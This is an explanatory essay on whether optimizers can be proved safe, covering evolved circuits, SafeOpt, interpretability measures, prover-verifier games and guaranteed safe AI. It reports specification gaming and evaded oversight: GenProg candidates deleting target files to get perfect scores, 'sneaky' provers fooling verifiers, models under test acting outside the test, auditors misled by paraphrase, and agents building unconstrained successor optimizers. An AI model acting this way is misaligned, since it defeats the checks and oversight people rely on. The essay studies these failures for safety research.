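The hardware premise failed in an experiment with an unusually clear domain. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by software. Each candidate was an 1,800-bit setting of a 10 by 10 corner of the chip, which gave 2^1800, or about 10^542, candidates. All the internal connections run in one direction, so no setting can join two outputs together or damage the chip. Thompson could let the algorithm try any candidate on the real chip without checking it first.

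The task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, ideally by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The circuit had no clock and no components outside the chip. A single cell responds within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat, and many people thought the task was impossible. The search started from 50 random settings. It scored each one by playing ten half-second tones in random order and comparing the average output voltage for the two frequencies, then kept the best setting and bred the other 49 from high-ranking parents. The best of the first 50 output a constant 5 volts for both tones. By about generation 4,100 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

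Thompson froze cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered, keeping each one frozen if the circuit still worked. The circuit needed only 32 of the 100 cells. Some of these had no path of wires leading to the output, yet freezing them made the circuit worse, in one case much worse. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. A proof at the level of logic gates would have wrongly treated those cells as irrelevant. This doesn't affect the argument that no setting damages the chip, because that argument relies only on the direction of the connections.

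The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had been tested. It worked perfectly over the 10 °C range that the chip had experienced during the search. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, its output for one of the two tones was no longer steady. Moving the best circuit to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%.

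Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe a similar search over ways of connecting ten transistors through programmable switches. The aim was a circuit that oscillates 25,000 times a second without using capacitors. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from nearby computers, and these signals were regular enough during the 2-millisecond measurement to look like an oscillation. The tracks on the circuit board, connected to an open switch, acted as an aerial.

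In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that used the oscilloscope measuring them as a path to ground and stopped working when someone unplugged it. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. The stated domain was connections between ten transistors, but the scored circuits also included the switches, the board, the measuring equipment and the room's wiring.

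None of these circuits hurt anyone, and they mostly show outside influences affecting a search, rather than a search affecting the outside world. But influence can go both ways. The nearby computers emitted radio signals without being programmed to, and a computer fitting a line to data presumably does too. This doesn't undermine StrivingForLegibility's confidence in line fitting, because radio emissions don't change the squared error, so the search has no tendency to favour lines that produce more of them. The circuit searches did favour odd physical effects, because their scores came from physical measurements. The hardware premise is therefore weakest when the score depends on the hardware's physical behaviour.

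### Candidates that run while being scored

One remedy is to score candidates in a simulation. Bird and Layzell point out that the experimenter must then program every way the environment can affect a device, which limits the possible interactions in advance. But simulations have their own faults. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The search produced braking forces so large that they overflowed the simulator's arithmetic, so the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero and gave a perfect score. This was a failure of the metric, not the domain, because every candidate was still a brake controller and no effect left the simulator.

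A simulation gives less protection when the candidates are programs that the search has to run. GenProg, another system in the collection, repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it. In one experiment, programs were scored by how closely their output matched a target output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the target files when it ran, and with the files missing, that candidate and all its peers received perfect scores.

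The experimenters were running programs that had permission to delete files, though they thought they were searching over repairs to a program. The files would have been gone whichever candidate the search returned, so checking the final answer would have been too late. The deletion also broke another assumption that *Selection vs Control* makes about selection, that the quality of one candidate does not depend on earlier choices. Removing permission to delete files would have prevented the deletion without anyone having to understand any of the evolved programs.

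Developers must run an AI system to test it, and in 2026 laboratories including OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that systems under test had acted on real systems outside the test. A stated domain is therefore a claim about what the machine can reach, and that claim needs its own evidence, no matter how carefully people have examined the candidates.

### SafeOpt and harm during the search

Some searches have to test their candidates in the real world. A doctor looking for the best pattern of electrical stimulation for an injured spinal cord can learn how well a pattern works only by applying it, and a bad pattern may be painful. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents an algorithm for such searches, SafeOpt. The algorithm chooses from a finite set of settings, and an unknown function f gives the true quality of each. Each trial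 of a setting x returns f(x) plus some noise. SafeOpt looks for a setting with a high value of f, but every setting it tries must satisfy f(x) ≥ h, where h is a fixed safety threshold.

Sui and colleagues acknowledge that this is hopeless without assumptions, and they make four:

- The user supplies a starting set of settings already known to be safe.
- The function is Lipschitz, meaning that its value changes by at most L for each unit of distance between settings.
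- The user knows a bound B on the function's norm, a number that measures how irregular the function is.
- The noise averages to zero and never exceeds a known size.

SafeOpt uses the trials so far to compute a lower bound ℓ(x) for each setting. If x is already in the safe set, it adds another setting x′ whenever

ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between the two. The justification is short. The true value f(x) is at least ℓ(x), and moving from x to x′ can lower it by at most L × d(x, x′), so f(x′) is at least h.

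Suppose a heat pump has settings from 0 to 20, and a score below 60 means that it may overheat. Let L be 5 points per unit. If setting 4 scores at least 70, there are 10 points to spare, so every setting from 2 to 6 is safe. If a trial then shows that setting 6 scores at least 75, there are 15 points to spare, and the safe set extends up to 9. If another trial shows only that setting 2 scores at least 61, the safe set extends down by just 0.2, to 1.8.

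SafeOpt considers the safe settings that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe set, then tests the one whose value is most uncertain. Sui and colleagues compared it with a variant that always picks the safe setting with the highest plausible value. The variant sometimes got stuck because it didn't test mediocre settings at the edge of the safe set.

The lower bounds come from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions. After each trial, it gives every setting x an estimated value and a standard deviation σ. The lower bound ℓ(x) is the estimate minus √β × σ, or an earlier lower bound if that was higher. The theorem states that, for a suitable β, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and SafeOpt identifies, after enough trials, a setting within ε of the best one it can safely reach. The user chooses δ and ε.

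With δ = 0.05, the chance that a run contains any unsafe trial is at most 5%, no matter how many trials it includes. The risk does add up over separate runs.

The search is not guaranteed to find the best setting overall. If the heat pump works best at setting 20 but everything between 10 and 12 scores below 60, a search that starts at 4 will never reach 20. The guarantee also depends on its assumptions being true. If the score can actually fall by 10 points per unit, setting 6 may score only 50, even though the rule certified it. Finally, the theorem applies only when a trial leaves the function unchanged. A trial that wears out the compressor may make a previously safe setting unsafe.

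Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on random functions, film recommendations, and recorded responses to 351 stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries. SafeOpt rarely chose anything below the safety threshold, while an ordinary algorithm with no safety constraint made such choices fairly quickly. In the film test, the threshold was the average rating. For one user, starting from *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt's first four recommendations all scored above the threshold, but the ordinary algorithm's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, did not.

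In practice the guarantee has often been missing. The formula for β in the theorem is

β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ),

where t is the number of the trial and γ measures how much the trials can reveal about the function. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound at the tenth trial already lies more than 200 standard deviations below the estimate, even if B is zero. A search that cautious would hardly move. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that, to their knowledge, every earlier implementation replaced the proven bound with a rule of thumb, usually 2 standard deviations, and so lost the safety guarantee. In their experiments such rules led to significant violations of the bounds even in fairly benign cases.

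Newer bounds solve that problem because they are only slightly wider than the rules of thumb, but they still require a value for B. Fiedler and colleagues also argue that engineers currently have no way to derive one from what they know about a machine. When they gave the algorithm too small a B, it made significant numbers of unsafe trials. Their alternative, LoSBO, relies only on L and a limit on the noise. If readings are off by at most 2 points, a reading of 72 means that the true score is at least 70, and the rule for adding settings works as before. LoSBO uses the Gaussian process only to choose among settings already known to be safe, so a poor statistical model can slow the search without making it unsafe.

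Fiedler and colleagues think it is reasonable to require L, because engineers can often get it from physics or detailed simulations. But *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. It estimates the norm from the data instead, and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. Some assumption about the untested settings is still needed, because trials between settings 2 and 6 can't by themselves rule out a sudden drop at 7.

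### Known algorithms and confined optimizers

SafeOpt shows how much people need to know about the surroundings even when they understand the algorithm completely. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes a proposal that relies more on understanding the algorithm. Developers would build a very powerful AI from algorithms that people understand, and its advantage might come from a very large computing cluster. It would not modify itself extensively, and people would continuously monitor its processes and the problems it works on.

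Using a known algorithm that never changes would help with the premise about the code, because a proof that it returns only members of the domain would stay valid. It does much less for the other premises. Thompson used a basically conventional genetic algorithm and knew every step of it, but the circuit it produced still surprised him. GenProg's scoring rule was also simple. A familiar training procedure can also produce a network that runs its own search. In a reply under Arbital's entry, a commenter also asks for internal representations transparent enough for people to monitor the AI's thoughts.

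The entry also explains why intending to build such an agent is not enough. People who wanted to do arithmetic differently couldn't rewrite their brains, so they made calculators out of things around them. An agent that can't edit its own code might similarly build another optimizer out of whatever it can reach. Its developers' proofs about the original code would still be true, but they would not apply to the new system.

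One commenter doubts that a ban on self-modification adds anything, arguing that self-modification is not meaningfully different from AI systems designing other AI systems, and that operators whose AI builds an uncontrolled successor against their wishes have already lost control. The reply is that systems good at designing algorithms will probably not help keep the results under control. The example given is Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which achieved some self-improvement but left all the problems of control to him. The commenter accepts that control may be harder to check without human judgment, but not that AI would be no help at all. For certification, the commenter's doubt seems right. A ban on an agent editing its own code closes one remaining route if building another optimizer is outside the agent's actual reach, but leaves the calculator route open if it is not.

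Dovetail's *Domain-limited optimization* hypothesizes that developers can safely build very powerful optimizers if the optimization affects only a limited part of the world's possible states, however strong it is within that part. It compares this to electricity. The energy in a power line could do great damage elsewhere, but engineers understand the physics well enough to know that it stays in the wire. A proof that an optimizer's effects stay within such limits would be stronger than a domain proof, because it would cover side effects during scoring and unexpected hardware behaviour as well as the returned candidate. Dovetail does not have such a proof, but speculates that systems theory could supply the right definitions.

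The electrical comparison supports the hypothesis less well than it appears to. In Thompson's chip the connections were fixed and one-way, yet cells with no wired path to the output still affected it. Engineers guarding against electrocution can ignore such leaks because a faint field carries too little energy to hurt anyone. But a search can exploit a leak that faint if doing so improves the score, so a confined optimizer would need limits on weak signals as well as on energy.

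Dovetail also warns that some systems may be confined only temporarily because they are metastable. For example, water cooled below its freezing point can stay liquid until something disturbs it. According to Dovetail, metastability is not well understood and such systems often take an enormous time to change, so an optimizer could stay inside its domain throughout a long trial and leave it years later.

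## What counts as legibility

Engineers have to understand the optimizer well enough to predict it if they are to limit weak signals or rule out a change that comes years later. StrivingForLegibility says justified confidence depends on "sufficient" understanding, but doesn't explain how to measure it. Other researchers have proposed definitions exact enough to test, but these give conflicting answers even for a three-line program.

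### Models a person can follow

Machine-learning researchers usually call this property *interpretability*. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objected that many papers claimed it for their models without defining it. He distinguished three kinds of transparency:

- A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output.
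- It is *decomposable* if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- It is *algorithmically transparent* if people can prove things about how it learns, for example that training always converges to a single solution.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models this way, and still calls interpretability ill-defined.

The line through three points is transparent in all these senses. Anyone can multiply by 1.5 and add 1/3, the slope is the rise per unit of x, and a short proof shows that no other line fits as well. With ten thousand inputs, people would understand the fitting procedure equally well, but nobody could do the sums in reasonable time. If the inputs were complicated combinations of raw measurements, the coefficients would mean little to a reader. Lipton therefore rejects the common claim that linear models are always more interpretable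 than neural networks. He adds that even a coefficient that looks meaningful can be fragile. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model includes old age and infancy.

The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats any simulatable model as also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That doesn't follow from Lipton's definitions. A person could work through a network of three neurons without knowing what any weight means or whether training would produce the same network again.

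"Reasonable time" is also vague, but researchers can measure something close to it. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey that tested simulatability with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. The survey tested decomposability by asking how the formula behaves when one variable moves within an interval.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the process, while simulatability and decomposability concern the trained model, the candidate the search returned. None of the three concerns the metric or the other candidates the search might have returned.

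### Understanding measured by the length of a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose a measure of legibility that doesn't depend on a reader's patience. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out, from a network's weights, which algorithm it has learned. Someone who understands the algorithm should be able to prove how well the network performs with less calculation than running it on every input.

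They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer with a single attention head, the component that sets how much weight each number gets. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average, and they all used much the same method. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so 43 gets about 40 times as much weight as 40. The head copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, and the largest becomes the model's answer. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01% of sequences contain nothing larger.

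Each proof has two parts. People write an argument that a program computes a valid lower bound on the accuracy of any model of this type. A computer then runs the program on one particular model. Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in that run.

The longest proof checks all 64^4 = 16,777,216 sequences. A shorter one uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. To show that the model is right on 10, 20, 50, 30, this proof only needs to check simpler sequences with the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other value, such as 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30. This leaves about 64^3 (260,000) combinations. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the model with simple approximations and assume the worst about the remaining error.

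| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Try only the simpler sequences | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Avoid trying all of those too | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without one trick for combining errors | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| A shorter proof with a cruder approximation | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

The trick matters because two quantities may depend on the same variable. Suppose one is 10y and the other is −10y plus something between −1 and 1, where y is either 0 or 1. Their sum is always at least −1, but adding their separate minimums, 0 and −11, gives −11. Moving −10y, the average of the second quantity, to the first cancels the 10y and gives the correct bound of −1.

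Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs generally relied on more understanding and gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was stronger for models that fitted the simplified explanation more closely, so a bad explanation measurably weakens the guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a test for any mechanistic explanation, whatever its source.

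Later researchers used it that way. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) compares rival explanations of networks that learned to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations of an icosahedron. The new explanation gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds than the earlier ones. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) criticizes an earlier account of networks that add numbers on a clock face for listing what one component does for every input. Such a list is accurate, but it compresses nothing and becomes impractical for larger inputs.

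The main obstacle to larger models is that small errors can compound. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the error after each layer is at most K times the error before it, plus a new error from that layer. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, ten layers give a bound of 0.01 × (2^10 − 1), or about 10. The actual errors may mostly cancel, but a proof can't use this unless somebody can explain why they cancel.

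That work also addresses a second obstacle, the need to write a new proof by hand for every model and task. It derives the proof from a crosscoder, which describes a network's activity in several layers at once as a combination of a few features. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the guarantee is informative for individual layers of one type but not for the model as a whole.

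Even a good accuracy bound may be too weak for safety. If every wrong answer were unsafe, a guarantee of 95.31% accuracy would allow a risk of almost 4.7% per run. After 22 runs, the union bound on the chance of at least one unsafe answer would exceed 100% and so rule nothing out.

### Translating a network into code

*Safety data sheets for optimization processes* suggests another standard, a documented codebase that people can read. It notes that nobody knows a general way to turn learned programs into one. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this conversion for small recurrent networks. Their method, MIPS, trains the smallest network it can find that does a task perfectly, then simplifies the weights. It looks for clusters in the network's hidden states and tries to match them to bits or whole numbers. It then searches for the shortest formulas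 that lead from one state to the next and writes them in Python.

A network that adds binary numbers, for example, had four clusters of hidden states, which represented two bits: the current digit of the answer and the carry. The resulting program does ordinary addition with carrying, and Michaud and colleagues used a separate verification tool to prove that it works for any two binary numbers.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo missed. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30. Michaud and colleagues had kept only tasks that their networks learned perfectly, so MIPS's 30 failures were failures to translate networks that worked. Some networks were too noisy. For the difference between two absolute values, for example, a few entries in the table of states were wrong, and no simple formula fitted them. Other networks, such as those that found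 the most frequent number in a list, stored information in continuous quantities that did not divide naturally into whole numbers.

A translation can be short and correct but still hard to read. One program for summing the last five numbers kept five variables with starting values such as 198 and −11, and updated one of them with `b - c - d - e + x + 480`. After MIPS had simplified the weights, the program just stored the last five numbers and added them up, so a reader can see from the code what it computes.

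Others make translation easier by restricting the network from the start. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from a specially built transformer. With one layer and one attention head, it never produced a valid program for the motion of a spring, but with two heads it produced a 28-line program in all three attempts. In StrivingForLegibility's terms, restricting the network this way limits the domain to networks people can expect to read.

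A proof about the code doesn't necessarily hold for the network, because the two may differ on inputs nobody has compared. The simplest solution is to run the code instead of the network.

### Answers a weaker checker can judge

Often a user needs to know only whether an answer is right. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, define legibility for that case. A prover writes solutions, and a weaker verifier judges them. The prover is legible to the verifier under two conditions:

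- *Completeness:* the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them.
- *Soundness:* the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any prover of the same model family, including one that is trying to fool it.

They tested this on school mathematics problems, with provers and verifiers from the GPT-4 family. When they rewarded a prover only for correct answers, its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them.

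Kirchner and colleagues then trained the two models against each other in rounds. In one setup, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. In each round, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover was then rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The verifier's training in the next round included these solutions.

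Over the rounds the helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end it was as legible as before training and much more accurate, though less accurate than the prover trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall in accuracy a *legibility tax*. The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch, according to a pilot study with some design flaws.

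Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller, and the solutions were accurate but hard to follow with one as large as the prover. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid losing accuracy by leaving the solver unchanged and training a separate translator to put its solutions into a checkable form. Accuracy didn't drop, but nobody has yet measured how much easier the translations are for people to follow.

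These verifiers are not strictly sound checkers. Kirchner and colleagues tried three kinds of attack on them and acknowledge they had no simple way to test every possible sneaky prover. The training also needs problems with known answers, which are scarcest in the areas where people most need help judging solutions.

### Three hard cases

Consider this program, which starts from a positive whole number n:

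```
while n != 1:
    n = n // 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3 * n + 1
print(1)
```

The Collatz procedure halves n if n is even, triples it and adds 1 if n is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. From 6 it goes to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. From 27 it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has proved it.

The table compares how the definitions apply to this program, to a machine-checked proof too long for anyone to read, and to a fluent but false explanation.

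| Definition | Unreadable proof | Collatz program | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency (Lipton) | Each step has a meaning, but nobody can work through them all | Easy to follow, though some inputs take many steps | People can follow the explanation but not the model |
| Short proofs (Gross and colleagues) | Little understanding, even if the guarantee is exact | A trivial proof that it never prints 0, but no known proof that it always finishes | Gives a weak guarantee or none |
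| Translation into code (Michaud and colleagues) | Only the checking program has to be readable | Already readable | Fails once somebody finds an input where code and network differ |
| A weaker checker (Kirchner and colleagues) | Passes | For one n, a list of the steps proves that it finishes | Should fail if the answer is wrong, but may pass if it is right |

Gross and colleagues' longest proof is a real example of the first case. At one operation per second, a person would need about 4.5 million years to work through it. It reflects the least understanding of any proof in their table and gives the best guarantee. Mathematicians have good reasons to want shorter proofs. *Ken Kunen* (2011), an account of Kunen's work in algebra, credits him with the view that people who use automated provers should look for conceptual proofs whenever reasonable. But mathematicians want such proofs in order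 to learn from them, while a certificate of safety only has to be correct.

The Collatz program shows that legibility depends on the claim as well as the system. A reader can quickly tell from its three lines of code that it will never print 0, which is the catastrophe in Garrabrant and Demski's example, but couldn't rule out a failure to finish if that were the catastrophe instead.

### Explanations that read well and are false

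Lipton describes a method in which one model learns to play a game and another learns to explain its strategy by imitating explanations from human players. Training rewards the second model for sounding like those players, so its explanations can be plausible but have little to do with why the first model chose its moves. People also give plausible but misleading explanations, and Lipton cites reports that attributing admissions decisions to an applicant's "leadership" often disguises discrimination.

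Explanations taken from inside a model can also mislead. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a simpler replacement network to imitate part of the model and read labelled features from that network. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives the example of an auditor who blocks a request because the leading features concern cultivating a pathogen. After a slight paraphrase of the request, the leading features concern workplace culture, and the auditor would let it through.

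They measured this in five families of language model by comparing the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase. In the worst layer of one replacement network for GPT-2, changing a single word left eight or nine of the 20 features in common, an overlap of 0.27. Rephrasing the whole sentence left about two. Most of the other replacement networks were more stable, but the active features changed substantially in all of them. Part of the change may reflect a real change in GPT-2, which itself predicted a different next word after 21% of the single-word changes.

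Ladner and Althoff point out that stable features would not be enough either, because a replacement network that always displayed the same harmless features would be stable but useless. They therefore also used neural-network verifiers to bound the difference between the replacement and the model across all the synonyms at once. Training the replacement with this in mind cut the bound by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2. Even then, they could prove survival for only two or three of the top 20 features, and their verifiers can't yet handle a whole model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports similar guarantees for vision models, where researchers can prove that a small part of a network agrees with the whole across a continuous region of inputs.

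Written reasoning raises the same problem. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from *explainability*, which concerns how the model actually reached its answer. A solution can be clear and correct even if the model reached it another way. They also warn that training a model's reasoning to look good may teach the model to hide its intentions. This is one reason to leave the original reasoning alone and train a separate translator.

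A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals what influenced its answer, as when GPT-5.2's reasoning recalled release notes that gave away a benchmark answer. But a reader who finds nothing suspicious can't conclude that nothing else influenced the answer. Written reasoning is good evidence for certification when people can check it without trusting the model that wrote it. They can check the steps of a proof this way, but usually not a model's account of its own motives.

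### Who has to understand what

In many searches, the people who rely on the result never need to understand the candidate. Nobody has to read K2's kernel programs, because a checker examines every one. Nobody has to follow Gross and colleagues' 33 million operations, as long as people can read the argument that the calculation gives a valid bound. In both cases, somebody has to understand the specification, why the checker can be trusted, and why no candidate can bypass it. Most users can leave this to specialists they have reason to trust.

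Checking a candidate against a specification works if the specification includes everything that matters. Lipton observes that people ask for interpretability when it doesn't. He cites a model that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death and assigned a lower risk to those with asthma. The prediction was accurate because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that kept them alive. An accuracy test could not reveal this, but a doctor who saw "asthma lowers risk" in a readable model would probably ask why. Reading a candidate can therefore reveal conditions missing from the specification, which a checker cannot find.

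The reader can be an AI model. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes networks for the video game Breakout whose weights AI models wrote directly, without training. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each translated Astra's network back into Python from its weights, without running it. Neither found any connection to the bricks, which the network ignores. GPT-5.6 Sol, which could not write a strong Breakout network itself, also translated Astra's network, and its code matched the network in every game state. So a weaker model could read what a stronger one had written, and people can check the translation by comparing its outputs with the network's.

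However, this network was unusually easy to read. Astra had set only 4% of its weights, while a network trained in the usual way for the same game used nearly all of them. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) similarly starts from an explanation, then writes weights to implement it. That avoids having to explain a trained network afterwards, but provides no way to read the trained networks already in use.

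### Opaque models and readable plans

*safety data sheets for optimization processes* recommends not deploying programs that nobody understands, and ideally not searching over them at all. When people need such a program anyway, the paper recommends the division of labour described earlier, in which a network builds the robot's map and a readable planner chooses its route.

The advantage is that people can prove something about the second half. If the planner always keeps the robot at least 30 cm from any edge on the map, and the map puts every edge within 20 cm of its true position, the robot stays at least 10 cm from any real edge. The proof needs only that one fact about the map, which people can test with a tape measure.

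Tests of the network's map cover only the rooms that someone has measured. The map must also keep representing the actual room, which depends on how the network is trained. If developers train it to match the room, training rewards accuracy. If they train it on how quickly the robot finishes its rounds, it may learn to draw walls that don't exist because they happen to make the planner take faster routes. The planner would still be readable, but the network would in effect be choosing the actions.

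The division is also less useful when most of the task is modelling. A readable rule such as "choose the treatment with the lowest predicted risk" depends almost entirely on the prediction, as the pneumonia model shows.

### Whether legibility is necessary or sufficient

Being able to read a system is not enough to be confident in it. People can read every line of the Collatz program and still not know whether it will stop for every input. Reading can also show that a search is unsafe, as with argmax when the floor fire scores highest.

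People also don't need to understand the process, the metric *and* the domain, although StrivingForLegibility's wording suggests they do. Any part can stay opaque if the argument for safety doesn't rely on it. If everything in the domain is safe, the metric can be unintelligible, and people need to know only that the process stays inside the domain. The bound for quantilizers holds for any metric, but it requires a trusted distribution and a process that samples from it correctly. K2's checks would work just as well if an inscrutable network proposed the programs.

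People need an argument for safety that someone competent can check. This is a weaker requirement than understanding the whole system, but it is hard to avoid. Even a long safe record, which seems to require no understanding, supports a prediction only if future runs resemble past ones. The heating controller that relied on its thermometer could have run safely for three million evenings before somebody installed it in the kitchen. Somebody would have to know about that reliance to recognize that the record doesn't apply there.

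## What a proof must assume about the world

The program that failed in the kitchen had worked in every other room, and only its surroundings had changed. A candidate is therefore safe or unsafe only for a particular use.

### A line that sets a dose

The domain proof for line fitting relied on the fact that a pair of numbers does nothing by itself. In an invented example, a hospital uses a fitted line to set the dose of a medicine. The line gives 4w + 40 milligrams for a patient who weighs w kilograms, and more than 6 milligrams per kilogram in the body is dangerous. An adult of 80 kg gets 360 mg, or 4.5 mg per kilogram. A child of 10 kg gets 80 mg, or 8 mg per kilogram, which may be fatal.

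A second domain proof can rule this out. A line with slope m and intercept c gives a safe dose at weight w if mw + c ≤ 6w. Both sides are straight lines in w, so if the inequality holds for the lightest and the heaviest patient, it holds for everyone in between. A search restricted to lines that pass these two checks can't return one that gives a dangerous dose. The line 4w + 40 passes if the hospital treats nobody under 20 kg.

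This proof still relies on facts about the hospital that studying the line won't reveal. If a nurse enters the adult's weight in pounds, the line treats it as 176 kg and gives 744 mg, or 9.3 mg per kilogram of actual weight. If kidney disease lowers a patient's dangerous level to 4 mg per kilogram, even the ordinary dose is too high.

Doses that are harmless singly can also be harmful together. Suppose the body removes half of the medicine every 6 hours. If the adult takes a second dose of 4.5 mg per kilogram 6 hours after the first, 2.25 remains from the first dose and the total rises to 6.75. With one dose a day, only a sixteenth remains by the next dose, and the peaks never exceed 4.5 × 16/15 = 4.8. Both schedules use the same single dose, so a proof about single doses can't distinguish them.

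The remedy is to treat the whole schedule as the candidate, just as the judge of an AI agent would have to evaluate the complete run instead of single replies. This only works if the system controls or has access to all the outputs that might combine. It could fail, for example, if a second doctor prescribes the same medicine and the system has no record of it.

So a domain proof about use also needs a specification of harm and a *world model*, a mathematical description of how a system's outputs affect its surroundings. Here the specification is that the medicine's level never exceeds 6 mg per kilogram, and the world model describes the rate at which the body removes the medicine. The theorem is then that every candidate in the domain meets the specification in every world the model allows.

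### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI system as *guaranteed safe* if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a *verifier*. The verifier establishes how far the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that converges with more computation.

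They also want the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to *over-approximate*, which means allowing for everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't. Suppose doctors don't know exactly how long a patient's body takes to remove half of the medicine (its half-life), but are sure it takes at most 8 hours. Then at most an eighth of the medicine remains after a day, and the adult's daily doses never bring the peak above 4.5 × 8/7, or about 5.1 mg per kilogram. This proves the schedule safe without measuring the half-life.

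Like the kernel's checker, an over-approximate model rejects some things that are safe, including schedules for some other patients. A child of 25 kg gets 5.6 mg per kilogram, and with a half-life of 8 hours the second daily dose would bring the level to 6.3, so the verifier rejects the schedule. But if the child's half-life is really 6 hours, the level would never pass 5.98 and the schedule would be safe.

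Nobody has to understand the AI system that proposes the schedules. The alternative is to make the system's decision rule readable and prove properties of it, but Dalrymple and colleagues think a readable world model may often be easier to get. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a strategy for playing chess well.

They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked as intended:

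| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned set of causal models, tested against models from scientists | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for a few properties that are easy to formalize | Randomized tests built from templates |
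| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic that relies on neural networks to recognize some human concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
| 5 | None, because the property holds in every possible world | Parts written by AI and all audited by people | The same attacks, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten and comprehensive | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
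| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known bound on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider a verifier at level 8 or above necessary for a strong guarantee. But a high grade in one column doesn't make up for a low grade in another. A level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator shows only that nothing goes wrong in the simulator. One system can use models of different grades, so a robot might have a physical model of its sensors and a much rougher one of the people around it.

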